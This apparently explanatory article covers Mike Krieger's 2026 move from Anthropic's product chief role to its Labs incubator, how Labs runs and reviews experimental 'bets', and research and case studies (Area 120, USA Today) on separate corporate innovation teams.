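# Mike Krieger's move to Anthropic Labs and the case for a separate team for experimental AI products

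## The January 2026 change and the people involved

Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot, a programming assistant and a component of other companies' software. On 13 January 2026 the company announced that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and its Chief Product Officer since 2024, was leaving that post to join Labs, Anthropic's small internal team for building and testing experimental products. Ami Vora, who had joined Anthropic weeks earlier, took charge of the Product organization, the larger group that runs and scales the established Claude products.

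Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. His sister, Daniela Amodei, is its president and chairs its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators in October before selling shares to the public. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

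Much of the argument about Labs concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The model receives a goal and chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Claude Code, which Anthropic previewed in February 2025, does this for programming. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries to fix whatever fails. The loop makes agents useful, but it also makes errors more serious, since an agent can delete a file, while a plain chatbot can only suggest deleting it.

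The day before the Labs announcement, Anthropic released Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, as a research preview. A research preview is an early public release of an unfinished product, usually to limited groups of users, so that the company can learn from how people use it. Outsiders run the product on their own files and accounts, with the understanding that the company may change it heavily or withdraw it.

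### What Anthropic published

Anthropic described the change in a short post, *Introducing Labs*. Labs already existed, despite the post's title. Anthropic was announcing "the expansion of Labs", a team that incubates experimental products at the frontier of what Claude can do. Krieger was joining it "to build alongside Ben Mann", which implies that Mann was already there. Vora would lead the Product organization and work closely with Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, on scaling the Claude products that millions of people use every day. Daniela Amodei explained that AI was advancing fast enough to require a different way of building and organizing.

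Anthropic said it wanted to hire "builders with a track record of creating products people love" but did not say how many or when. It also advertised for builders on X, in a message that appears in eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026), again without saying how many. The January post also did not give Krieger's new title or say who he would report to, when Labs began or how many people were in it.

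### What The Verge reported

Krieger's new title comes from *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026), which the technology news site The Verge published the same day. Field reported that Labs had started in mid-2024 with two members, that Krieger and Mann would now lead it together, and that Krieger would report to Daniela Amodei. Vora, whom Field described as the company's current "head of product", would take over Krieger's duties. Neither Anthropic nor Field said whom Vora or Mann would report to.

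Krieger's new title, according to Field, would be "member of technical staff". Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, made the phrase familiar in the twentieth century, and AI companies now give the title to engineers and researchers at very different levels of seniority. It carries no managerial rank. The title understates Krieger's standing, because although he gave up a "chief" title and a large department, he reports directly to the company's president and co-leads a team. It does fit his wish, as he told The Verge, to be "hands-on at the frontier".

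Field also reported that the company hoped to double the number of people in Labs within six months, or by mid-July 2026. It would be hard to hold Anthropic to this target, because the company's own post didn't mention it and neither the post nor Field's story gave the size of the team in January. Later retellings present the hope as fact. For example, Mythos, a website of notes on people and companies, describes Labs as "doubling headcount in H1 2026".

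Field's details are probably right. Field had statements from both Krieger and Daniela Amodei, so the company evidently cooperated with the story, and nothing in Anthropic's post contradicts it. But the two-person start, the title, the reporting line and the hope of doubling come only from Field's report, and should not be attributed to Anthropic's announcement.

### Krieger, Mann, Vora and Patil

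Krieger, a software engineer from São Paulo, met Kevin Systrom at Stanford University, and they founded Instagram together in 2010. They first planned an app for checking in at places, then cut it down to photos alone. Krieger was chief technology officer until 2018, by which time Instagram had grown to a billion monthly users. He and Systrom then founded another company and in January 2023 launched Artifact, a news app that used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. They shut it down a year later because too few people were interested. Yahoo bought it in 2024, according to Mythos. Krieger's experience with both products is relevant to a job that consists of starting small products and finding out which ones people want.

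Anthropic hired Krieger in May 2024, the same month as its first chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, lists Krieger's title at the time as Head of Product, while Anthropic and Field use Chief Product Officer. Anthropic and Field also say he held the job for two years, which rounds up from about 20 months, counting from May 2024. The rounding makes it harder to see that Krieger and the Labs team arrived within a few months of each other, and that Labs had been running for nearly all of his time as product chief.

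Like Krieger, Ben Mann came to the joint leadership of Labs from Anthropic's product work. Mythos lists him as a co-founder, and Field described him as the company's product engineering lead until the change.

Vora's background is in much larger consumer businesses. According to *Ami Vora*, a page of personal notes, she spent more than 15 years at Microsoft and Meta. At Meta she was vice president of product for Facebook's advertising, vice president of product and design for WhatsApp, and a director at Instagram. In December 2022 she became chief product officer of Faire, an online wholesale marketplace. Mythos places all fifteen years at Meta, but the two sources agree on WhatsApp and Faire. Mythos dates her arrival at Anthropic to December 2025, which matches Anthropic's "end of 2025". Her experience suits the job she took over, making existing products work for very large numbers of people.

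Patil came from the payments company Stripe, where he had been chief technology officer. Gend's *Anthropic reshuffles exec team to expand ‘Labs’ incubator* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog, dates his move to October 2025.

Anthropic did not point out that Vora had been at the company for only about a month, and Patil for about three, when they became responsible for scaling Claude. The outgoing product chief and the product engineering lead, who both knew the products far better, were now working on experiments. This could be read as a sign of how seriously Anthropic took Labs. It also meant that the established business depended on newcomers, though they had long experience of that kind of work.

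### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Many news reports in April 2026 still called Krieger Anthropic's Chief Product Officer, three months after he had left the post. Old biographies are a likely cause. The conferencing software company Webex listed him as "Lead of Anthropic Labs" on *Enterprise & AI*, its page for a talk, but began his biography by saying that he "is the Chief Product Officer at Anthropic". The biography also called him chief executive of Instagram, which was Kevin Systrom's job, and once referred to him as "Kevin", so the writer had evidently adapted a text about Systrom.

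Vora holds the title of Chief Product Officer. In January Anthropic wrote only that she would lead the Product organization, without naming a title. By about May 2026 the company was calling her Chief Product Officer in a post from Claude's X account, which advertised a conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei that she would moderate. The post is summarized in traeai's *Ami Vora 最新动态*, a page from a Chinese news aggregator.

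The evidence about Anthropic's top two executives is more recent. The company's October filing names Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei, to whom Krieger reports according to Field, as president. The evidence that Patil is chief technology officer is weaker because it dates from January. The arrangement in December 2026 is most likely still the one Anthropic announced in January, with Krieger and Mann at Labs, Vora in charge of Product and Patil in charge of technology.

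### Anthropic's size and funding

Labs began as a tiny part of a fast-growing company. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year by November 2024, and reached 1,097 in 2025. When Anthropic expanded Labs in January 2026, it was reportedly planning to raise $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation, Field wrote. In May it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

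Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Axios estimated that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the January figure (cited in Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic already had ample money before the offering. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

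The company's sales figures need more care because many are for run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve rather than revenue earned over a year. In May 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That is about $3.9 billion for one month.

Judging by the quarterly results, the May figure was a fair description of the company's sales at the time. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives actual revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, 45% more than in the previous three months. That puts April to June at about $11.6 billion, or just under $3.9 billion a month. The May figure was still a projection. A company growing this quickly has a run rate far above its revenue for the previous twelve months, and if sales fall in the month used as the base,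 the annual figure falls in proportion.

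## Anthropic's case for a separate team, and how Labs works

Anthropic's argument for moving two of its senior product people to experimental work starts with how quickly its models improve. Each new Claude model can do things the previous one could not, so an idea that fails in spring may work by autumn, and a product built around last year's limits may already be out of date. Finding out what has become possible is different work from running a service that millions of people rely on, so Anthropic wanted a small team for it, close enough to its researchers to start on a product before any model was good enough to run it.

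### How fast the models change

Anthropic released four models in six weeks in late 2026. Its home page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, lists Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and its *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But a new model does not always bring new abilities. Anthropic advertised Sonnet 5.5 partly on price and speed, which help existing products more than they make new ones possible.

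Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code as a member of the first Labs team, recalled on Lenny's Podcast, in a transcript published by Versolexis, that the tool wrote perhaps 20% of his code when Anthropic released it in February 2025, perhaps 30% in May and all of it by November. Better models explain only part of the rise, because Cherny's team was also improving the tool, and he probably used it more keenly than most people. Even so, within nine months it had taken over the typing of code, which was one part of his job.

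In a podcast interview transcribed in Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, Krieger argued that software companies used to have years to move customers from an old idea of a product to a new one. He thinks they now have about three months, and that a company unwilling to rethink its product that quickly will lose to one that starts from scratch.

### Finding products and scaling them

In its January post, Anthropic described product work as a sequence that starts with trying out Claude's newest abilities. Early users then test rough versions, and the company builds the successful ones into products that customers can depend on. Daniela Amodei grouped this work into two jobs, discovering products and scaling them responsibly, and said Labs gave the company "room to break the mold and explore".

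Krieger had seen the two jobs conflict. About six months after he became product chief, he told Every, Anthropic shipped a big redesign of Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. The team was proud of it, but an angry customer wrote in to say it had made 20 hours of training material they had just recorded for colleagues useless. Similarly, when Anthropic discussed removing Styles, a little-used feature for setting how Claude writes, the team found that a few companies depended on it completely. At one, the chief executive had written a house style and given it to every employee.

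Anthropic did eventually remove Styles, as Krieger mentioned on 2 July 2026 in *How Anthropic Builds* (Krieger and swyx, 2026), an onstage interview at a conference for AI engineers. But the discussions took time, and every feature like it needs separate ones. An experimental product has no customers with 20 hours of recordings, so its makers can redesign or abandon it within days.

This is a good reason to keep experiments away from products that businesses depend on, but a weaker reason to have a separate department. Some teams can apparently both experiment and run a major product. Krieger himself praised the Claude Code team, which runs one of Anthropic's most important products, for treating the deletion of features almost as a duty.

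### Building for a model that does not exist yet

When Cherny joined Anthropic in late 2024, Mann told him to build for the model that would exist in six months, according to a secondhand account in *Inside Anthropic Labs*, a newsletter article (Cuofano, 2026). If a team starts designing a product only once a model is good enough, it will release the product months after the model. Starting early means putting up with a clumsy product for a while, but the team learns from its first users and has something ready when the better model arrives.

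Claude Code fits this description, though less closely than Cuofano suggests. Cuofano describes it as barely usable for its first six months, until Anthropic released the Opus 4 model in May 2025. But Cherny told the technology newsletter Platformer, in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that much of the company was using his prototype every day within a few weeks. People already liked the tool, and the later models made it capable of doing most of their programming.

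Following Mann's advice requires some idea of what the next model will be good at, which gives a team inside Anthropic an advantage. Mann told Business Insider, which profiled him and Labs in September 2026, that before work on Claude Code began, researchers had tipped off his team that a new model was showing promise as a coding agent. An outside company would have had to wait for the model's release to learn this. *70%项目注定被砍*, by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and *Anthropic Labs揭秘* (2026), by the AI news outlet 机器之心, retell the profile at length in Chinese.

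Cherny has also offered a different reason for experimenting. He thinks a model can often do something useful before anyone has built a product that lets it, which he calls a "product overhang", and he told Platformer that he still has this feeling about today's models. Mann's advice is nearly the opposite, that a team should build the product before the model is good enough for it.

Early word from researchers helps Labs only with models that are not yet released. If a released model has abilities that no product uses, any start-up that pays for access to Claude can discover them too. Claude Code probably benefited from both early information and unused abilities, since Cherny's first version ran on a model that Anthropic had already released. It is therefore hard to say how much of its success came from being close to the researchers and how much from an engineer having time to experiment.

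### Why Krieger gave up an executive post

Krieger's reasons were more personal than the company's. He told swyx that as product chief he would write a strategy document and ask Claude to criticize it, while he watched colleagues build things with the models all day. He spent his weekends catching up. His fear of missing out kept growing until he decided that it was "way too interesting a time" to stay in the job. He added that several former chief technology officers of other companies had made the same choice and joined Anthropic as ordinary engineers.

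The change coincided with Krieger's first look at early internal versions of the models that became Mythos and Fable. Until then he had broken each task into steps and led the model through them. Now he described the result he wanted and let Claude work out how to get there. In one case he asked it to convert a Labs project of a couple of hundred thousand lines of code from Python to TypeScript, which he said would have been a dumb idea by the standards of his earlier career. He set up a process in which Claude translated the code, compared the two versions and corrected its work repeatedly. The new version was finished when he came back on Monday.

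Krieger thinks good products are still hard to make, even though AI can write code quickly. He and Systrom spent almost a year on Burbn, the check-in app they turned into Instagram after it failed. Instagram took about three months. Krieger recently had Claude rebuild Burbn, which took about two hours. But he and Systrom had spent that year learning which features nobody wanted, and he told Every that models are still much better at adding features than at deciding what to cut. If he is right, a team like Labs can build prototypes almost as fast as it can think of them, and is limited mainly by how well it knows what people will use.

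None of this explains why the experiments need their own team. Krieger could have written software in almost any engineering job at Anthropic. His account does support the company's first premise, because he says he felt he was losing touch with what Claude could do while he was in charge of its products.

### Bets, reviews and graduation

Labs has about 20 members, according to the Business Insider profile, and they rotate in and out. They call each product idea they test a bet. Mann described the team as a true start-up incubator and said he expects most bets to fail.

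Krieger told Every that Labs will not start a project without someone who has a founder's conviction about it, preferably about the problem rather than a particular solution. Labs learned this by looking back at some of the projects it had closed and realizing that nobody working on them had really believed in the idea. The person with conviction may be a designer or an engineer but is seldom a product manager, and Labs had only one product manager at the time of the interview.

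Often a designer and an engineer then work on the bet together, with the designer pushing the idea forward and the engineer following to make sure it works. The designers write almost as much code as the engineers. Other members of Labs join for a few weeks if the bet needs, say, someone who understands databases or someone skilled at writing instructions for models. Although the team makes prototypes, Krieger also hires people with deep experience of large systems, because he has found that Claude can build a product in hours that looks finished but fails as soon as people rely on it.

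Labs deliberately keeps these groups small. Krieger found that adding people to an idea one person can still hold in their head slows it down, because they spend their time agreeing on who will do what. Four people form six pairs who may need to coordinate, and eight people form 28. He had made this mistake at Artifact, his news app, where he and Systrom hired a team of about eight before they knew what readers wanted. They ended up debating the next step in crowded video calls. Cherny recommends giving a new project slightly too few people. He said on Lenny's Podcast that an engineer working alone has every reason to hand as much of the work as possible to Claude.

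The team tries a prototype on Anthropic's own staff first and may then offer it to a limited group of outsiders. Krieger told Every that one recent Labs project went wrong before it got that far. Features took so little effort to build that the team kept adding them, until the product had too many combinations to test or to explain to a newcomer. Labs now tries to launch earlier, and when a design is too complicated, the team discards it and builds a second version, which takes days. Krieger's model for this is Cowork. After Anthropic had explored the idea for a long time, a team built the first public version in ten days and left out a hundred things it could have included.

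Every two weeks, Labs reviews every bet in a meeting it calls "persevere or pivot". The team can continue with a bet, change its direction, merge it into another or close it. Krieger says that Labs has closed projects in nearly every cycle, and that people take closures less personally the more often they happen. *How Anthropic Builds* (Krieger, 2026), the conference's written version of the talk, describes a meeting to shut down a bet he had worked hard on. He opened the meeting by telling his colleagues that he was sad and frustrated, so that they would feel free to admit the same.

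Labs separates leading a project from managing the people on it. It closes bets so often that if the same person did both, as in an ordinary company, it would have to reorganize every two weeks. Each bet has a lead who is responsible for the result but usually manages nobody. Engineering managers look after the same people from one bet to the next and help them find work that excites them. When Labs closes a bet, its members return to the common pool.

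Successful projects leave Labs. Mann told Business Insider that a project usually moves to its own team elsewhere in Anthropic once more than about four people are working on it, and that Claude Code and Claude Design, a tool for making prototypes and slides, both left this way. The change seems to be gradual. Krieger said in July that Claude Design had begun as a loose group and that Anthropic had started hiring people specifically for it after it caught on. Moving popular products out spares Labs the bug reports and customer requests that would soon occupy all 20 people. But as 机器之心 points out, it also means that Labs keeps losing experienced members and has to teach new ones how to work together and what the researchers are doing.

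Mann also told Business Insider that other product engineering teams at Anthropic have set up similar groups for bets, which suggests that his colleagues think the method works. But if an ordinary product team can run bets beside its main product, the method doesn't require a separate Labs, and the case for one depends more on its freedom from customers and its closeness to research.

### What a success rate of 20 to 30% means

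Mann put the success rate of bets at 20 to 30%. A team that can make enough attempts needs only a few successes. Twenty people in teams of four can run five bets at once, or ten in two rounds. If each bet has a 20% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. With a success rate of 30%, it is about 97%. On average, two of the ten would succeed at the lower rate and three at the higher.

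The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes the bets are independent. Labs builds all of them for the same next model, so if that model is worse than expected, they may all fail together.

Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that the next model turns out well. If it does, each bet has a 40% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every bet fails. Each bet still has a 20% chance overall, and the average number of successes in ten is still two. But the chance of at least one success falls from 89% to just under 50%, because half the time every bet fails.

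Real bets are less closely linked than that. Some use abilities that Claude already has, and Labs can revive an idea that failed only because the model was too weak. But the bets also share reviewers and first users, who work at an AI company and are more patient with unfinished software than most people. The chance of at least one success in ten bets probably lies between the two figures. Successes should also tend to come in clusters, when a new model makes several ideas work at once.

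It is also unclear what Mann counts as a success. Krieger's account of the reviews allows a rough check. If Labs closes at least one bet in each fortnightly cycle, it closes at least 26 a year. If those are the 70 to 80% that fail, Labs makes about 33 to 37 bets a year, of which seven to eleven succeed. People outside Anthropic associate far fewer products with Labs. Mann may be counting much smaller results, such as a feature that another team took over. He told Business Insider that some prototypes had ended up inside other products, including Claude's Chrome extension. Or the figure may just be a rule of thumb. Cherny gave a similar figure on Lenny's Podcast, where he said of innovation in general that it is fine if 80% of ideas are bad.

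The same arithmetic suggests that the reviews are in tension with the advice to build six months ahead. If Labs runs five bets at a time and gets through 33 to 37 a year, the average bet lasts seven or eight weeks. A product designed for a model six months away would face about 13 reviews before that model arrived, and it would not yet work very well at any of them. Even if each review had only a 5% chance of wrongly closing the bet, the bet would have about a 51% chance of surviving all 13.

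Labs therefore needs a way to tell a bad idea from a good one that needs a better model to work. The team can run a prototype on early versions of the next model and see whether it improves. It also helps that Labs requires a person with conviction, who will argue for a project through its poor early months, although conviction can just as easily prolong a bad project. The method ultimately depends on the judgment of the people in the review, which no outsider has been able to assess.

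### How products feed back into research

Labs also passes information from products back to researchers. When a model can't do what a team needs for a product, the researchers learn what to improve. Mann gave Business Insider two examples, which 李 retells. Labs pressed Anthropic's researchers to make an audio model better at understanding Amharic, a language spoken in Ethiopia, and work on Claude Design made the company more interested in the quality of its models' visual output.

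Mann describes the goal of Labs as enlarging AI's "action space". In machine learning, the term means the set of actions available to a system at each step. Mann uses it more loosely to mean what a model can get done in the world, which is limited by both the model's intelligence and the product around it. Krieger gave Every an example of a limit set by the product. A person using Claude.ai asked Claude to add a document to a project, and Claude replied with instructions for doing it by hand because the product gave it no way to add the document itself. Cowork gives Claude more freedom. When Cowork's built-in tool for reading PDFs failed on one of Krieger's documents, Claude could write a small program to read the file instead.

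Feedback of this kind was part of the reason Anthropic makes products. Mann recalled that he had to persuade the company to release any a few years ago, when colleagues were discussing whether charitable money could pay for its research. Cherny told Platformer that if Anthropic was going to build something, it had to involve coding, because a coding product would help the company make better coding models and study their safety.

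Labs's own contribution is harder to judge. Mann's two examples are plausible, but he gave no measurements, and Anthropic could learn about a model's poor Amharic from any customer who speaks the language. But Labs can find such gaps before there are customers, by attempting things no current product tries to do.

Mann would like to extend this way of working to the physical sciences. He told Business Insider that he hopes Labs will contribute to breakthroughs in biology and clean energy storage, and that speeding up science is how AI will begin to do more good in the real world. Other parts of Anthropic have a head start in biology. By September, the company was running experiments in its own laboratory, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026). In October it published *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*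 (2026), a study it credited to its Science team. A Claude model designed small proteins meant to attach to the toxins in scorpion venom, and two outside companies tested 211 of the designs. If Labs moves into biology, it will need to find work that the Science team is not already doing.

### Whether Labs doubled in size

Field reported a hope that Labs would double in size, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it did, because there is no public headcount for January or July. The nearest figure is Business Insider's "about 20" from September, which is approximate, since 李 writes both "about 20" and "fewer than 20" in the same article. If Labs did double on schedule and then stayed the same size, it had about ten members at the start of the year.

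A January team of ten is plausible. Labs had two members in mid-2024, and the first team Cherny described to Platformer adds up to five: himself, one person each for MCP and Skills, and two for the desktop app. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools, and Skills are packaged instructions that teach Claude a particular task. But a January team of seven or 15 would be just as consistent with what Anthropic has made public, and if it was 15, Labs would have missed its target by a wide margin.

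Even a reliable headcount would be a poor measure of Labs' progress, because people leave Labs when their projects succeed. Suppose Labs began the year with ten members and hired ten more, and two bets then graduated with five people each. Labs would be back to ten in July despite having launched two products. If it hired the same ten people and nothing graduated, it would have doubled as planned without launching a product. The number of bets that Labs starts, closes and graduates in a year would be a much better measure.

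### Whether the first Labs team had disbanded

Labs may not have existed continuously since 2024. Cuofano writes that the original team of five disbanded and that Anthropic restarted Labs in January 2026, this time as a permanent part of the company. Anthropic described the change only as an expansion, and in a message on X, which eWeek reproduced, it presented Labs as a single team with a single track record.

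Cherny, who was a member of the team, has given an account that falls in between. On Lenny's Podcast he said Krieger and Mann had started the team up for "round two". He also referred to the first team in the past tense when speaking to Platformer, and Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) called him "then an employee" of an experimental division that he compares to Bell Labs. A second round implies that the first had ended, but leaves unclear whether Anthropic closed the team or its members left with the products they had made.

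The second explanation is more likely. Each of the five had built a product or helped build one, and as those products grew, they needed the people who had made them. Cherny, for example, went on to run Claude Code. A team that small could lose all its members to their products without anyone deciding to disband it, and Krieger and Mann would then have had to rebuild it almost from nothing.

Five people produced Claude Code and MCP in 2024 and 2025. The larger team Krieger joined in 2026 uses the system he describes, with fortnightly reviews, bet leads and separate managers. The early successes are therefore limited evidence for that system, which has to be judged by the products the larger team makes with it.

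## The doubt about separate innovation teams

Many large companies have set up teams like Labs, and many of those teams closed without producing much. Sceptics think the separation is to blame. A team that works apart from the main business loses touch with the company's customers and with what its managers care about. If a project succeeds anyway, the team hands it to a department that didn't ask for it and has little reason to look after it. When the company wants to save money, a team that brings in no revenue is easy to cut.

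Mann joined such a team, Google's in-house incubator Area 120, in 2018, according to 机器之心. Google has since cut almost all of the incubator.

### Innovation theater

Steve Blank, an author and adjunct professor at Stanford University, dismisses many corporate innovation programs as "innovation theater". Blank (2019), in *Why Companies and Government Do “Innovation Theater” Instead of Actual Innovation*, traced the problem to the way companies grow. A start-up takes risks until it finds a product people want. As it gets bigger, it adds procedures for work such as hiring, purchasing and legal review, which let it repeat its success without disrupting its existing business. Each procedure also slows the company's response to anything new. In time, the people who make products report to the people who run the procedures.

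When a new threat appears, these managers turn to what they know. They bring in consultants to redraw the organization chart, hold hackathons and design workshops, or try to reform the procedures. Blank accepts that workshops can shape a company's culture, but he thinks they rarely lead to a product it can ship. Smith reported in *Can Innovation Theater Ever be a Good Thing?* (2022) that Blank later said such theater produces "coffee cups, lanyards, posters" and little that affects sales or profit.

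Labs members spend their time building software, so Labs is not theater in this sense. It also addresses one of Blank's complaints, that the people who create products have no organization, authority or budget. But if ordinary procedures can stop a large company from making new products, they can also stop a Labs project once it joins the rest of Anthropic.

Smith also quotes Alex Slawsby, an executive at the innovation network InnoLead, who thinks theater can be worthwhile when a company wants to look more innovative to its customers. Labs may be useful in this way too. Anthropic was reportedly planning to raise money when it announced that a co-founder of Instagram would be building its experiments, and the publicity may have helped.

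### Exploration and exploitation

Critics and defenders of separate teams both rely on a distinction between exploration and exploitation that the organization theorist James March drew in a 1991 paper. Exploration is searching for new possibilities through experiment and risk, while exploitation is making better use of what an organization already knows. Every organization needs both, but they compete for the same money, people and attention.

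Organizations tend to favor exploitation because improving an existing product usually brings results soon and fairly predictably, while most experiments fail and the rest may take years to succeed. An organization that repeats whatever has worked will explore less and less, and may be unprepared when its market changes. March also described the opposite trap, in which an organization tries one new idea after another and never gets good at any of them.

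In a 2016 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Charles O'Reilly, a management professor there, calls the main obstacle the "success syndrome". Once a company has found the right strategy, it does better the more closely it fits its organization to that strategy, but the close fit makes it harder to do anything else. Krieger's angry customer with 20 hours of training recordings is a small example, since each customer who relies on a product gives its makers another reason not to change it.

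In 1996 O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, another management scholar, proposed a remedy they called the ambidextrous organization. The company puts exploration in a separate unit with its own staff, methods and culture, but the unit's leaders work closely with the senior executives who run the established business. The separation protects experiments from the habits of the established business, and the close work between leaders gives the unit access to that business's money, expertise and customers.

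### A study of 35 attempts

O'Reilly and Tushman reported a test of this idea in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). With three colleagues, they examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They judged success by a new product's commercial results or by whether the company applied what it had learned.

| Structure | Where the project sat | Attempts | Success rate |
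|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments and management | 7 | About 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the organization but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | 0% |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the organization and its management hierarchy | 4 | 0% |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit under the existing senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The 25% can't be exact, since one success in seven is 14% and two in seven is 29%. More than 90% of 15 means at least 14 successes.

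Projects that changed structure partway through showed the same pattern. Eight switched to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them then performed substantially better. Three switched away from it, and two of them did substantially worse. The established business also usually held steady or improved under the ambidextrous design, but often declined under the others.

The gap between 14 successes in 15 and at most two in 20 is too large to be chance, even in a small sample. But the companies chose their own structures, and executives are more likely to give a separate unit and their own attention to a project that already looks promising. O'Reilly and Tushman were also testing a theory they had proposed eight years earlier. They looked for companies attempting both kinds of innovation at once. They do not say whether the people who judged each project's success knew how the company had organized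 it.

The sample of completely isolated teams is too small to draw a conclusion from. All four failed, but even if such teams normally succeeded 30% of the time, the top of Mann's range for Labs, four in a row would fail about 24% of the time (0.7^4). At a success rate of 20%, the figure is about 41%. The 90% is also not a fair standard for Labs, because the companies in the study had committed to launching a breakthrough, while Mann's figure covers prototypes that Labs may have tried for only a few weeks.

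O'Reilly and Tushman found that functional designs did as well as ambidextrous ones in only one case, when a company meant a new product to replace an existing one directly. This exception could matter to Anthropic, because an agent can take over much of what people do with a chatbot. By late September 2026 the company had merged Cowork with its chat product, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026). A separate team may have little advantage in making products that replace existing ones.

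USA Today tried both isolating its online news service and integrating it with the newspaper. In 1995 the publisher, Tom Curley, chose Lorraine Cichowski to start the service. She hired people from outside and put them on a different floor from the newspaper. By the end of the decade the site made a small profit but was growing slowly. Cichowski belonged to Curley's executive team, but the other executives saw her unit as a competitor and shared little with it. The unit ran short of cash and began to lose talented staff.

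Cichowski wanted to make the site a separate company, but Curley decided to tie it more closely to the newspaper and replaced her in 2000. The heads of the print, online and television operations began to meet every day to share stories, and their bonuses depended on the growth of all three. Curley also dismissed 40% of his executive team. The three operations kept their own staff and cultures. USA Today made $60 million during the dot-com collapse, when other newspapers' profits plunged. Having its leader on the executive team had not been enough for the online unit, because the other executives also needed a reason to help it.

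Later research supports a weaker version of the theory. *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Paulina Junni and three colleagues, found that organizations that both explored and exploited tended to perform better. The link was stronger outside manufacturing and when researchers relied on people's impressions of performance. Many studies of this kind measure whether a company does both kinds of work, not whether it uses a separate unit for one of them. They are therefore better evidence that companies should experiment than that they need a team like Labs to do it.

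### Google's Area 120

Google started Area 120 in 2016, hoping to keep employees' start-up ideas inside the company, as Fortune (2016) reported. Google was known for letting staff spend 20% of their time on their own projects. At Area 120 they could work on them full-time, and the unit's name comes from adding 100 and 20. The unit funded more than 200 ideas.

Like Labs, Area 120 said its successful projects "graduated" into the main company. GameSnacks, a collection of simple browser games, went to Chrome, and Tables, a tool for tracking work, went to Google Cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Google reduces Area 120 funding and cuts projects by half* (2022) counted both as successes but noted that none of the unit's graduates was a household name.

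For most of its life, the unit sat three layers below Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, even though he had to approve every project's exit, according to 9to5Google's *Google reorg creates new ‘Labs’ group focused on ‘high-potential, long-term projects’*. In November 2021, Google moved it into a new internal group called Labs, under Clay Bavor, who reported directly to Pichai.

Despite the promotion, Google halved Area 120's staff in September 2022, cut its projects from 14 to seven and told it to concentrate on AI, 9to5Google reported. The people who lost their places had until the end of January to find another position at Google, and that same month Google cut about 12,000 jobs across the company. Nearly everyone at Area 120 outside three surviving projects lost their job, according to Bloomberg's *Google Slashes Most Jobs at Area 120 Incubator as Part of Cuts* (2023). The surviving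 projects included Checks, a tool for complying with privacy rules, and Aloud, which dubs videos into other languages, according to Android Police. Aloud moved to YouTube and became its automatic dubbing feature.

If those three were among the 14 projects from the previous September, about 21% survived, which is close to the success rate Mann gives for Labs. But Google ended the others while it was saving money and changing direction, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were bad ideas.

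Shortly after the layoffs, a former member of Area 120 said anonymously in a newsletter from The Verge that Pichai had never given the unit a clear purpose. He came closest in its second year, when he said he expected more apps and fewer marketplaces or tools for businesses. The former member also said that the needs of Google's product divisions always came first, and that the unit lost time arguing with lawyers over matters such as YouTube's terms of service. People in the product divisions had no reason to help, because letting an Area 120 project launch would not win them a promotion.

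This is one person's account, but it resembles what happened to the online unit at USA Today. The newsletter also compared Area 120 with the New Product Experimentation team, a similar unit that Meta set up a few years later, and concluded that neither had achieved much.

Products that graduated from Area 120 did not always last either. Tables became an official Google Cloud product in 2021. Four years later, Google announced that it would end support after 16 December 2025 and advised users to move their data to Google Sheets or AppSheet, according to TechBriefly's *Google to discontinue Google Tables in December 2025* (2025). Neowin's *Google Tables work tracking app is shutting down after five years* noted that Google had closed Stack and Keen, two other Area 120 products, in 2024. But Google also closes many products that began in its ordinary divisions, and four years is long enough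 for a product to fail for reasons unrelated to its origins, so a sceptic who blames the closure of Tables on its start in a separate team may be wrong.

### Google Labs and NotebookLM

The former member was just as doubtful about Bavor's Labs group, which took over what remained of Area 120. He told The Verge that the group wanted to use AI without knowing what problem to solve, and that it would produce "cool technology demos, but not much more".

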